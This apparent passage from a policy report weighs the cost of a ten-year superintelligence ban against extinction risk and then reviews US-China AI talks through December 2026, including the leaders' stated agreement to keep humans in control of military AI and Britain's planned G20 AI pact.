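A ban could also last much longer than a review, so it would have to reduce the risk of extinction by more to justify the deaths caused by delay. To prevent as many expected deaths as it causes, a ten-year ban would have to cut the chance of extinction by about 0.07 percentage points if each year's delay leads to 600,000 deaths, and by about 7 points if it leads to 60 million. Anyone who thinks the risk is as high as Tegmark does could consider the ban justified in either case, as long as ten years of research would make superintelligence much safer.

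### The United States and China in December 2026

The American and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI, but they have not agreed to limit what anyone may build. They had held their first AI dialogue by 24 September 2026 (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). That week they announced that they would continue the talks and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term, while China's State Council called them an "AI Dialogue" (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*).

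On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). This part of the talks most resembles the cooperation between drug regulators, who agreed on how to test before they relied on one another's results. China already has a kind of approval system. Since 2023 companies there have generally had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering a generative AI service to the public. But those checks mostly concern political and other forbidden content, so American officials would learn little from them about the risk of losing control of AI.

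Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to always keep people involved in major military decisions made with AI, and that competition between the two countries would not affect this. No written statement released after the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance. Xi told Trump that they should work together to keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

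The day after the meeting, Trump said that AI "may be too super" and that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", but he gave no details or timetable (KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026)). This was a change, because he had long argued that regulation would help China. But he had also said at the summit that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, which would seem to rule out an inspection agency. Bessent still wanted American companies to keep their lead, which he called the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A government with that view would find it hard to accept a treaty that stopped both sides.

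Chips could also disrupt the talks. China threatened to retaliate against restrictions the United States announced just before the summit, and their trade truce expires in January, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

Britain takes over the G20 presidency at the Miami summit. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants rich countries to agree on common AI standards in a "pact" at the following summit, in Manchester in November 2027. enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, which summarises a Politico report, says that few people know what form the pact would take, and that it would need approval from both the United States and China. Burnham will probably avoid any major move in Miami and begin with private talks.
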